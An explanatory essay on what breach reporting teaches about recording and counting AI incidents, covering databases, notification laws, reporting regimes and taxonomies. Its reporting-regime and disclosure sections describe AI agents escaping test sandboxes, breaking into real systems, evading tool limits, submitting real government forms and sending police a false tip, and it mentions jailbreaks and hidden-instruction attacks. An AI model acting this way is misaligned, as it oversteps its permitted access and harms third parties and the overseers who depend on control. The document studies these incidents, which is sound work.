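# What cyber breach reporting teaches about recording causes in AI incident databases

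## Breach records, AI incident records and the path from event to trend

An incident database is a collection of reports about things that went wrong, sorted so that people can look for patterns. Privacy groups, companies and government agencies have kept databases of data breaches since the mid-2000s. Since about 2018, several groups have done the same for artificial intelligence, recording cases in which an AI system, or someone using one, caused harm. Both kinds of database produce yearly totals, which readers tend to treat as measurements of risk.

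The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a record 3,322 data compromises for 2025, 79% more than five years earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using figures from the AI Incident Database (AIID), gives 362 AI incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Concluding from either increase that the danger has grown requires further assumptions.

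First, the count would have to measure the right thing. In the same breach data, the number of notices to victims fell by 79% from 2024 to 2025, from about 1.37 billion to 279 million, because 2025 had no giant breaches like those in 2024. Breaches may therefore have hurt far fewer people, even though they became slightly more frequent.

The count would also have to reflect the danger and little else. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. Roughly:

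recorded incidents = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × share of those events that reach the record

Exposure here means the amount of use, or the opportunity for harm. If twice as many people use chatbots, or newspapers cover them twice as much, the count can double even though each conversation is as safe as before. Anyone who reads the increase from 233 to 362 as a rise in danger per use therefore needs to know how exposure and reporting changed. A claim about causes, such as "misuse is rising", also requires records with enough information to distinguish misuse from other causes, and the people classifying them must have applied the same criteria in both years.

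### Incidents, breaches and causes

Definitions of *incident* differ between databases. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR, 2026) defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, such as a flood of junk traffic that knocks a website offline. It defines a *breach* as an incident in which data have demonstrably reached someone unauthorised. One example is the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US health-payments firm, which affected 192.7 million people according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026).

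AI databases start from harm instead. The AIID's editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to the database's definition as quoted in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). This includes the *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the word "incident" only for events that led to harm, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains. The same behaviour can fall into either category. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes in July 2025. If a permission check had blocked the command, the event would have been a near miss.

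A *failure* is an AI system behaving in a way its developer or operator did not intend. In a case on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, a transcription tool at an Australian medical appointment reportedly wrote into a patient's record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. *Misuse* is a person using an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, as when a Californian police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. In VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), the coding scheme behind the DBIR, misuse covers only the abuse of trusted access. The officer's searches would count as misuse in both senses, but a stranger making fake nude images with a public app would count only in the AI sense.

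A *contributing factor* is a condition that made an incident possible, more likely or worse without being its sole cause. For instance, the Replit agent could issue destructive commands without anyone approving each one. The *root cause* is the factor investigators name as the underlying origin, and they have to choose where to stop looking. Stanford HAI reports that when xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, the company blamed its content controls, while critics blamed the earlier decision to loosen them.

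### Who keeps the records

Verizon, the US telecoms company, has published nineteen editions of the DBIR. The 2026 edition draws on more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including incident-response and forensics firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Agreements with partners and customers limit the raw data Verizon can release, so it also runs the public VERIS Community Database. Verizon started that database with about 1,200 incidents from the US health department, state attorneys general, media reports and press releases. Its coders pick most cases at random but deliberately add healthcare and priority cases, which they tag so that researchers can correct for them.

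The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) is a US nonprofit, founded in 1999, that helps victims of identity crime. Its staff track public reports of data compromises.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US privacy group, compiles the Data Breach Chronology from government sources only. When a company notifies several states about one breach, the group clusters the filings into one event. Its *Data Breaches* page listed 106,453 notifications and 40,116 unique events on 25 November 2026. According to the *Data Breach Chronology FAQ*, the chronology is not a complete record of US breaches.

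The US health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces medical privacy rules and runs the *Breach Portal*, where the department must by law post breaches affecting 500 or more people. The office's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 counts 663 breaches of that size, 9% fewer than the year before, and 74,299 smaller ones. Healthcare providers, insurers and other organisations covered by the rules file the breach reports themselves.

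These collections give different breach counts, and there is no reason to expect them to match. For 2025, the ITRC recorded 3,322 compromises and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded 4,080 events. Verizon's count of 22,000 covers 145 countries and a slightly different period.

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

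The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software instead of editors to scan news in many languages. It also tracks hazards, meaning potential dangers. The resulting database is much larger, with 435 incidents logged in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID recorded for all of 2025.

An independent initiative runs the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Its editors choose cases by hand from public sources and accept submissions. They include controversies as well as incidents.

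The MIT AI Incident Tracker, run by the research group MIT FutureTech, relabels the AIID's incidents by cause, domain and severity. It adds no incidents of its own, so it misses any that the AIID misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also uses MIT's cause and domain categories, applying them to 1,200 AIID incidents with a language model.

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is the newest and narrowest. It catalogues publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools and permissions. Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and kept 487 records. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

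Stanford HAI observes that the AIID and AIM both show a sharp increase. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC as all consisting of incidents from published news, so a surge of press interest would raise the counts in all three. The agreement between the AIID and AIM is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Relying on news also skews the databases' contents towards large, English-speaking companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own use of incident data.

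### From an event to a trend line

After an event occurs, somebody notices it and somebody makes it public. An editor or agency admits it to a database, a coder labels it, an analyst counts the records, and a reader compares the count with an earlier one. Information can be lost or changed at each step.

With AI, someone has to notice both the harm and the AI system's part in it. In October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. His reported use of ChatGPT to plan the attack appeared in the prosecutors' indictment, and without that document there would have been no reason to record the case in an AI incident database. Automated monitoring is only a partial solution. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

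In AIR, researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities account for 285 records, and only five of those involve realised harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered. The other 202 records, which cover attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, include 179 with realised harm. A year in which security researchers publish a lot will therefore have more records but a smaller share with realised harm.

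The AIID sometimes adds incidents long after they happen. It added the Zürich case in September 2026, nearly two years after the stabbing. In the same week it added the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant for stalking, which a local television station had reported in October 2022.

The next step is to label the event. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper describing the attack has "real-world" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues code the attack as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. Another coder might well have followed the title. Labels also determine which events are counted in a percentage. Verizon reports that attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, but the chart behind that figure leaves out every breach labelled Error or Misuse.

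Counting events requires deciding which records describe the same one. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse grouped 8,019 filings into 4,080 events for 2025, and the AIR team merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates. Totals that combine databases without this step measure something different. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from three repositories, warns that its figures count reported incidents, not distinct failures. A database's sources and counting rules can also change. In April 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse announced six new state sources and a rewritten grouping algorithm in *The Data Breach Chronology Now Tracks Vendors* (2026). Either change can alter the count even if no new breaches occur. Published totals may also be revised slightly. By July 2026, the Identity Theft Resource Center was reporting 3,321 compromises for 2025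 in *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), one fewer than in January.

A record can carry several dates, and trends over time depend on which one is used. Change Healthcare, whose breach is the largest in healthcare on record, sent its final notification in October 2025, twenty months after the attack. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse therefore includes the breach in its 2025 figures, where it accounts for more than half of the people affected. The health department's report for 2024 includes a hacking breach of about 192 million people, evidently the same one.

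Comparing incident counts also requires a denominator, the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. They found two matching AIID incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that about 2.4 million of 4 million conversations went badly in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. Recorded incidents rose sixfold, while on those estimates bad conversations rose by about two thirds and the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to all chatbots, and the team's own model gives only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. But a sixfold rise in recorded incidents is compatible with chatbots becoming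 safer per use.

### Where the analogy with breaches is weak

Breaches have a clearer legal definition than AI incidents. Under US health-privacy rules, a breach is any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information that the rules forbid and that compromises its security or privacy. An organisation must presume a breach unless an exception applies or a risk assessment shows a low probability of compromise. People can still dispute borderline cases, but they have a written definition to refer to. For AI, regulators have defined only narrower terms. The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" and California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident", but neither law defines "incident" in general, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

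A breach also usually has a human attacker. Verizon's chart of how attackers got in covers 19,905 of its more than 22,000 breaches, even though it leaves out errors and the abuse of trusted access. Breach coders can therefore start by asking who did it. In AIR, 92 of the 487 records have no adversary, and those 92 account for 87 of the 184 cases of realised harm. These figures depend on what people chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail unprovoked, but they are enough to show that a coding scheme for AI incidents can't assume an attacker.

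It is also harder to tell where one AI incident ends and another begins. Breach databases have this problem to some extent, since one hacked supplier can set off dozens of notifications, but those notifications trace back to a particular intrusion. When one model gives the same bad advice to thousands of people through many different products, there is no intrusion to trace back to, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such incidents as an open problem. The 12 self-harm incidents that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AIID for 2025 vary widely in scope. Some describe one person, while others summarise a company's statistics or a survey of harmful chatbots, and together the 12 entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

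Finally, nobody has the job of finding out what happened. The AIID's founders took aviation safety as their model, but aviation has specialist investigators who publish what they find. Since the beginning of 2023, the AIID has invited developers and deployers to fill the gap with official responses, but Richards and colleagues found one attached to only 5.8% of the new incidents. For most of the rest, the database contains only what a journalist could find out about the causes.

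## Which events reach a database and what counts as one

The share of harmful events that reach a database depends on three steps: noticing, disclosure and admission. Written as probabilities (P):

recorded count = events × P(noticed) × P(disclosed if noticed) × P(admitted if disclosed)

Suppose 1,000 events happen in a year. People notice half of them and disclose 40% of those, and editors admit half of what they hear about. The database gains 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100 records. If a new law raises the disclosure rate from 40% to 60% the next year, the database gains 150 records. A chart of records added per year would show a 50% jump, even though the number of events stayed at 1,000.

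The probabilities can also differ by cause. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 events are misuse and 500 are failures. Police and courts publicise misuse, so 60% of noticed misuse cases become public. Companies keep quiet about failures, so only 20% of noticed failures do. The database then holds 75 misuse records and 25 failure records. Someone judging by the database would conclude that misuse is three times as common as failure, when the two were equally common.

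Nobody knows the real values for AI. Breach researchers have managed to estimate a few of theirs, because disclosure rules vary between American states.

### Notification laws and the breach count

California's law, in force since 2003, was the first in the US to make companies in general tell people that someone had taken their personal data. By 2015 every state except Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota had such a law, and those three passed theirs in 2017 and 2018. Breach counts that start in the mid-2000s therefore cover years in which reporting became compulsory state by state, and some of their growth would have appeared even if attacks had not changed.

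*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) lists how state breach notification laws differed in the mid-2010s. In 39 states, a company had to send notices only if it judged that the breach was reasonably likely to harm customers. Twenty-two states required companies to inform the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, but only seven published the breach details and notification letters. Eight states explicitly covered the copying of paper records. The same theft of paper files could therefore lead to a public letter in one state and no notice in another.

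The US health department's public list of health data breaches also has a size threshold of 500 people affected. Fewer than one in a hundred of the breaches in the department's 2024 figures reached it. If small breaches mostly come from misdirected letters and large ones from hacking, anyone who works from the public list will overestimate the share caused by hacking.

### Estimating the breaches that stay out of sight

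Bisogni and colleagues compare breaches to an iceberg. At the bottom are breaches the organisation never detects. Above them are breaches it detects but tells nobody about, and then breaches it reports to the people affected but that don't become public. The tip is the breaches that become public, and only these can appear in a list such as the ITRC's.

One comparison suggests the hidden part is large. In 2014, four states whose attorneys general published the letters had 14% of US firms but accounted for about 40% of the breaches on the ITRC's list.

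To put a number on the gap, the researchers took 1,502 breaches that the ITRC had listed for 2014 and 2015 and counted them by state, sector and year. They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. In outline:

log(expected reported breaches) = constant + log(number of firms) + sector effect + effects of the state's legal provisions

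States where the attorney general publishes the letters had 43% more reported breaches than otherwise similar states. The coefficient was 0.361 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the count by e^0.361, or about 1.43. A duty to inform credit agencies was associated with 34% more reported breaches, and the exemption for breaches judged harmless with 21% fewer.

Provisions that capped fines or gave customers a right to sue made no detectable difference. Nor did informing an attorney general who did not publish the letters, which was associated with a 5% increase (95% confidence interval −14% to +28%).

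The researchers then used the model to predict how many breaches would have been reported in 2015 if every state had required notice to credit agencies, published the letters and dropped the exemption. The result was 1,264, compared with the 781 that became public. By that estimate, the public list contained about 62% of the breaches it would have under the strictest combination of rules. Most of the gap came from the publicity provisions, not the exemption.

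That estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 7% to 93% around the 43% effect. The model assumes that firms in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state, so it counts any real difference in security between states as an effect of the law. The ITRC also assigns each breach to the state of the company's headquarters, whereas the legal duty depends on where the customers live. The researchers reran the model without the finance and business sectors, which contain the most multi-state companies, and the effects stayed in the same direction. The estimate leaves out breaches that companies illegally concealed or never detected, so if the model is roughly right, the full shortfall was larger.

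Small breaches were also evidently more likely to stay hidden when news of a breach depended largely on customers speaking up. This was the case in states where companies had no duty to inform credit agencies and the attorney general did not publish letters. The median reported breach in those states involved 2,929 records where companies did not inform the attorney general, and 6,000 where they did. Both medians were higher than under any other combination of rules.

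Detection may also vary by cause. Retail and other business had the lowest rate of reported breaches per firm. The rate was about 12 times higher in education and about 9 times higher in medicine. In the 2014 letters, hacking caused 133 of the breaches in retail and other business, compared with 107 expected if causes had been spread evenly across sectors. Accidental disclosure caused 29, compared with 51 expected. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that these firms fail to detect many of their breaches. Shops may also make fewer accidental disclosures than schools and hospitals do, and we can't tell from the letters which explanation is right.

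A different method, capture-recapture, estimates a total from the overlap between lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attacks on Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2023, combining police reports with two other sources. As an invented example, suppose the police know of 200 attacks, a second list has 100, and 20 appear on both. The police then know of a fifth of the attacks on the second list. If they also know of a fifth of all attacks, the total is about 1,000.

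That step requires the two lists to be independent. If companies that call the police are also more likely to appear on the second list, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

Kumar and colleagues explain that the duplicates AIR's team found among its candidate records cannot be used to estimate how many events stayed hidden, because their sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random. For example, a newspaper that picks up a story from a security blog hasn't found the event independently.

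### When AI developers have to report

For AI, legal duties to report are new and cover few events. Sidhu and colleagues compare the EU, Californian and New York definitions, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe the position at the end of November 2026. The main rules are these:

| Rule | Event that triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (providers of high-risk AI systems) | A "serious incident": a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
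| EU AI Act, Article 55 (developers of the most powerful general-purpose models) | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 (frontier developers) | A "critical safety incident": death or injury after someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, death or injury after loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
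| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed timetable for reporting incidents, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that determine which systems it covers. The reporting duty that has mattered in practice is in Article 55, which requires developers of the largest models to report incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them.

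One trigger in California's definition doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's legislature started with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, then adopted California's definition. The 72-hour deadline should make reports arrive sooner in 2027, but it gives no reason to expect more of them.

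The best-known test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's definition.

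OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report it is disputed. Fischer and Presta think it arguably fell outside the definition of a serious incident, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

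No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such breakouts. In October 2026 the White House began building its own reporting process. As a first step, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by AI products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It also warned them that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to design a reporting system. The system is meant to cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

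The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much wider trigger for reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central term, "control incident", as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a control near miss and sets up channels for reporting both to the agencies. If an attacker directed the agent's actions, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, those actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Whoever files the report therefore has to judge the cause before deciding whether the event qualifies.

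The three approaches would produce very different counts from the same events. An event that a developer doesn't have to report in California could be a possible serious incident in Europe and a control incident under the federal guidance. GovAI recommends a legal duty to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. If legislators agree, the number of reports will jump in the year the law takes effect, even if the models' behavior hasn't changed.

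Whether such a jump would appear in public databases depends on what the authorities publish. Reports under these rules go to the AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services and federal agencies. A news-based collection such as the AIID gains nothing from a report the government doesn't publish. In the breach evidence, informing an attorney general was associated with a clear rise in the public count only where the attorney general published the letters.

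The duties don't cover some developers and users. New York defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that this test ignores how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it uses and where people deploy it. The test also helps little with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't report an incident on someone else's computer that it doesn't know about. Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

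Fear of liability also discourages disclosure. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when would help prevent the next incident, but would also help anyone suing the company. In November the task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit liability for twelve months for companies that report voluntarily. The source is *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent that cites an unnamed official, so the claim needs better confirmation. If the report is right, the government moved from threats to incentives within about a month, and either could change how much companies disclose.

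### Noticing and choosing to publish

A developer can disclose only what it has noticed. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how much this depends on how hard a company looks.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but someone had misconfigured them.

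That search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed some, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

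All four break-ins had happened by the end of July. Anthropic's count rose from zero to three to four because the company kept looking. The wider search makes it less likely that a fifth of the same severity was missed, but it relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude, and its conclusion did not cover less serious cases.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes a set of less serious cases. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

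Some details of two of the form cases became public. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In the other case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

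Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the event. According to Hoefer's dates, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A rule against delayed notification would have shortened the delay by days at most, unless it also led the company to monitor its tests more closely.

Anthropic could still choose how much to publish about the cases it had noticed. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. A database editor working only from what Anthropic published might struggle to match a case to a statement from the affected organisation, and could record the same event twice.

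Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised.

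Given these differences, comparing developers by their number of recorded incidents would be unfair to those that search for incidents and publish them. The cluster of breakouts in the summer of 2026 is not good evidence of a sudden change in how models behave, either. One of Anthropic's four breakouts dated from January, and Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Matias and Zhang also note that several developers found previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents soon after OpenAI's.

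Records of AI agents depend heavily on a few willing publishers. AIR has 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. For 75 of them, the first source is a single security blog, Embrace the Red. Ten websites account for 170, just over half. If that one blogger stopped posting for a year, AIR's count could fall noticeably even if agents were no safer.

### What counts as one incident

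The visa case could be one incident, because one model kept making the same mistake, or 20, because it submitted 20 applications. Either count is defensible, so a database needs a rule for choosing between them.

Organisations that count breaches have long had this problem with supply-chain attacks, which reach many organisations through one supplier. In the first half of 2026, the Identity Theft Resource Center recorded 38 supply-chain breaches, which affected 206 entities and led to 280.6 million notices to victims. The number of breaches is the right measure of how often such attacks succeed, while the number of entities shows how far the damage spread among organisations. The number of notices comes closest to the number of people affected, although one person can receive several.

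A single event can dominate one of these measures and barely affect another. The breach of Canvas, an education platform, produced an estimated 275 million notices. Canvas must be one of the 38 in the supply-chain total, because that total and the Canvas estimate add up to more than the 471.2 million notices the ITRC counted for all breaches in the half-year. Canvas accounts for about 98% of the supply-chain notices, and the other 37 breaches average roughly 150,000 each. The Canvas figure is uncertain because it covers all reported victims, and nobody has confirmed how many were in the US.

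Notice counts can also change more after publication than compromise counts. The ITRC's count of compromises for 2025 barely changed between January and July 2026, but its count of notices rose from about 279 million to 297.5 million.

In the AIID, heavy coverage of one event adds reports but not incidents. The database had about four reports for every incident in March 2026. Drawing on their experience of running it, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is often difficult to decide which reports belong together.

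Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The harm continued long after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. The AIID has one entry for the scandal, although each family could reasonably count as a separate incident. An analyst plotting incidents by date has to assign the scandal to a single year, even though it lasted for many years.

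Disinformation campaigns are similar, in that what counts as one incident depends on how journalists report it. When journalists report on one deepfake in detail, such as a fake video of Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, the editors can give it its own entry. When journalists describe a whole campaign, the editors often have to record it as one incident because the reports don't separate its parts.

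Repeated incidents are also hard to count. Car crashes involving the same driver-assistance system sometimes get separate entries and sometimes don't. The AIID has one entry for a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The AIID's editors proposed recording repeats as "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. This keeps repeats from inflating the main count, but editors have to know the cause. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one from another.

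The AIID includes cases of possible harm to society as a whole, which its editors consider perhaps the hardest to compare with others. One entry concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly injured, and the possible harm is to public debate. In a yearly total, this entry counts the same as a single crash.

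AIR has stricter rules. It counts registry records, each of which can represent an event, a campaign, a coordinated security advisory or a distinct vulnerability. A campaign that plants hundreds of malicious files gets one record, however many people download them. The 20 visa applications would probably get one record on the same principle. If researchers disclose a vulnerability and attackers later exploit it, AIR creates a second record only when the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question of whether anyone suffered harm.

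To apply these rules, Kumar and colleagues looked for candidates that shared identifiers, sources or quotations, had matching vendors and dates, or had similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging reduced the 602 candidates by 19%, to 487 records. Without this step, some events would have been counted more than once, especially the most widely reported ones, which are the most likely to appear in several sources.

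AIR admits an event only if a working source and a word-for-word quotation support it, and the team set aside 52 leads that lacked such support. It excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, and jailbreaks that only produce text, unless a jailbreak exposes a concrete security or safety failure. A wave of deepfake fraud could therefore raise the AIID's total without changing AIR's. AIR does accept vulnerabilities that researchers have only demonstrated, whereas the AIID files harms that have not yet occurred under "issues", separately from its incidents.

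AIR logs how each candidate maps to a final record and why the curator merged it, so anyone who wants to count vulnerabilities and campaigns separately, or undo a doubtful merge, can recalculate the total.

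## How breach taxonomies learned to separate actor, action and effect

Once editors have decided which events to include, someone has to record the cause of each one. The simplest method is to pick one label per event from a fixed list. Several breach databases do this, although two security researchers explained in 1998 why a single list works badly.

By the late 1990s, many organisations were collecting data on computer security incidents, but each used its own terms, so nobody could combine the results. Howard and Longstaff (1998) wanted to make the data comparable in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*. Howard worked at Sandia National Laboratories, and Longstaff worked at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center had handled internet security incidents since late 1988.

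### Six tests and a seven-step chain

Drawing on earlier work by the security author Edward Amoroso, Howard and Longstaff listed six properties of a satisfactory taxonomy:

- **Mutually exclusive:** an item that fits one category fits no other.
- **Exhaustive:** the categories cover every possibility.
- **Unambiguous:** the definitions are clear enough that coders aren't left guessing.
- **Repeatable:** classifying the same item again gives the same result, whoever does it.
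- **Accepted:** the categories are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt them.
- **Useful:** people can learn something about the field from the results.

They then applied these tests to schemes already in use. One was a list of 24 terms that included "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does damage when some condition occurs). A virus can contain a logic bomb, so the two categories overlap. Removing the overlaps wouldn't help much, because attackers combine methods and a single attack would still need several terms. Longer lists cover more cases but soon become unmanageable, and one already had 96 terms.

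A very short list that sorts attacks by result, into corruption, leakage and denial of service, has much less overlap between categories. But an analyst who knows only that an attack caused leakage knows little about how it worked.

Howard and Longstaff gave up on finding one label for a whole incident. They split it into seven steps and classified each step separately:

attacker → tool → vulnerability → action → target → unauthorised result → objective

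For example, a professional criminal (attacker) runs a password-cracking program (tool) against an account that still has its default password (vulnerability). The criminal logs in (action) to the account (target), gains unauthorized access (result) and uses it to make money (objective). An action and its target form an *event*, and the five steps from tool to result form an *attack*. An *incident* consists of the attackers, their objectives and one or more related attacks, so a single incident can include several methods used by the same attacker.

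The seven steps have 45 categories in total. Picking one from each step gives 258,720 possible paths, although many make no sense, such as logging in to a stray computer component. The 45 categories can therefore describe far more attacks than a list of 96 terms.

Some categories within a step still overlapped. For example, toolkits and scripts were separate categories of tool, but a toolkit usually contains scripts. Howard and Longstaff's rule was to record only the most sophisticated tool, which makes the labels mutually exclusive but leaves the simpler tools unrecorded. They accepted that a taxonomy only approximates reality and would fall short on some of their own tests, especially when the data are imprecise, as most security data are.

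The chain covers only deliberate attacks, which is a larger gap for a breach database. A clerk who posts a medical record to the wrong patient has no tool and no objective. Such accidents are common. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, 94% of the health-data breaches that affected fewer than 500 people in 2024 were unauthorised access or disclosure, a type that includes misdirected letters, faxes and emails.

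### One label per breach

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse covers accidents as well as attacks, using these main codes:

| Code | Meaning | What the code mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HACK | Cyberattack from outside, such as malware or a network intrusion | Who acted and what they did |
| INSD | Internal threat from an authorised user | Who acted |
| DISC | Unintended disclosure, such as a misconfiguration | Whether anyone intended it |
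| PHYS | Theft or loss of physical documents | What went missing |
| PORT | Breach of a portable device, such as a laptop or phone | Which device |
| STAT | Breach of a stationary device, such as a desktop or server | Which device |
| CARD | Payment card compromise, such as a skimming device on a card reader | What they did and to what |

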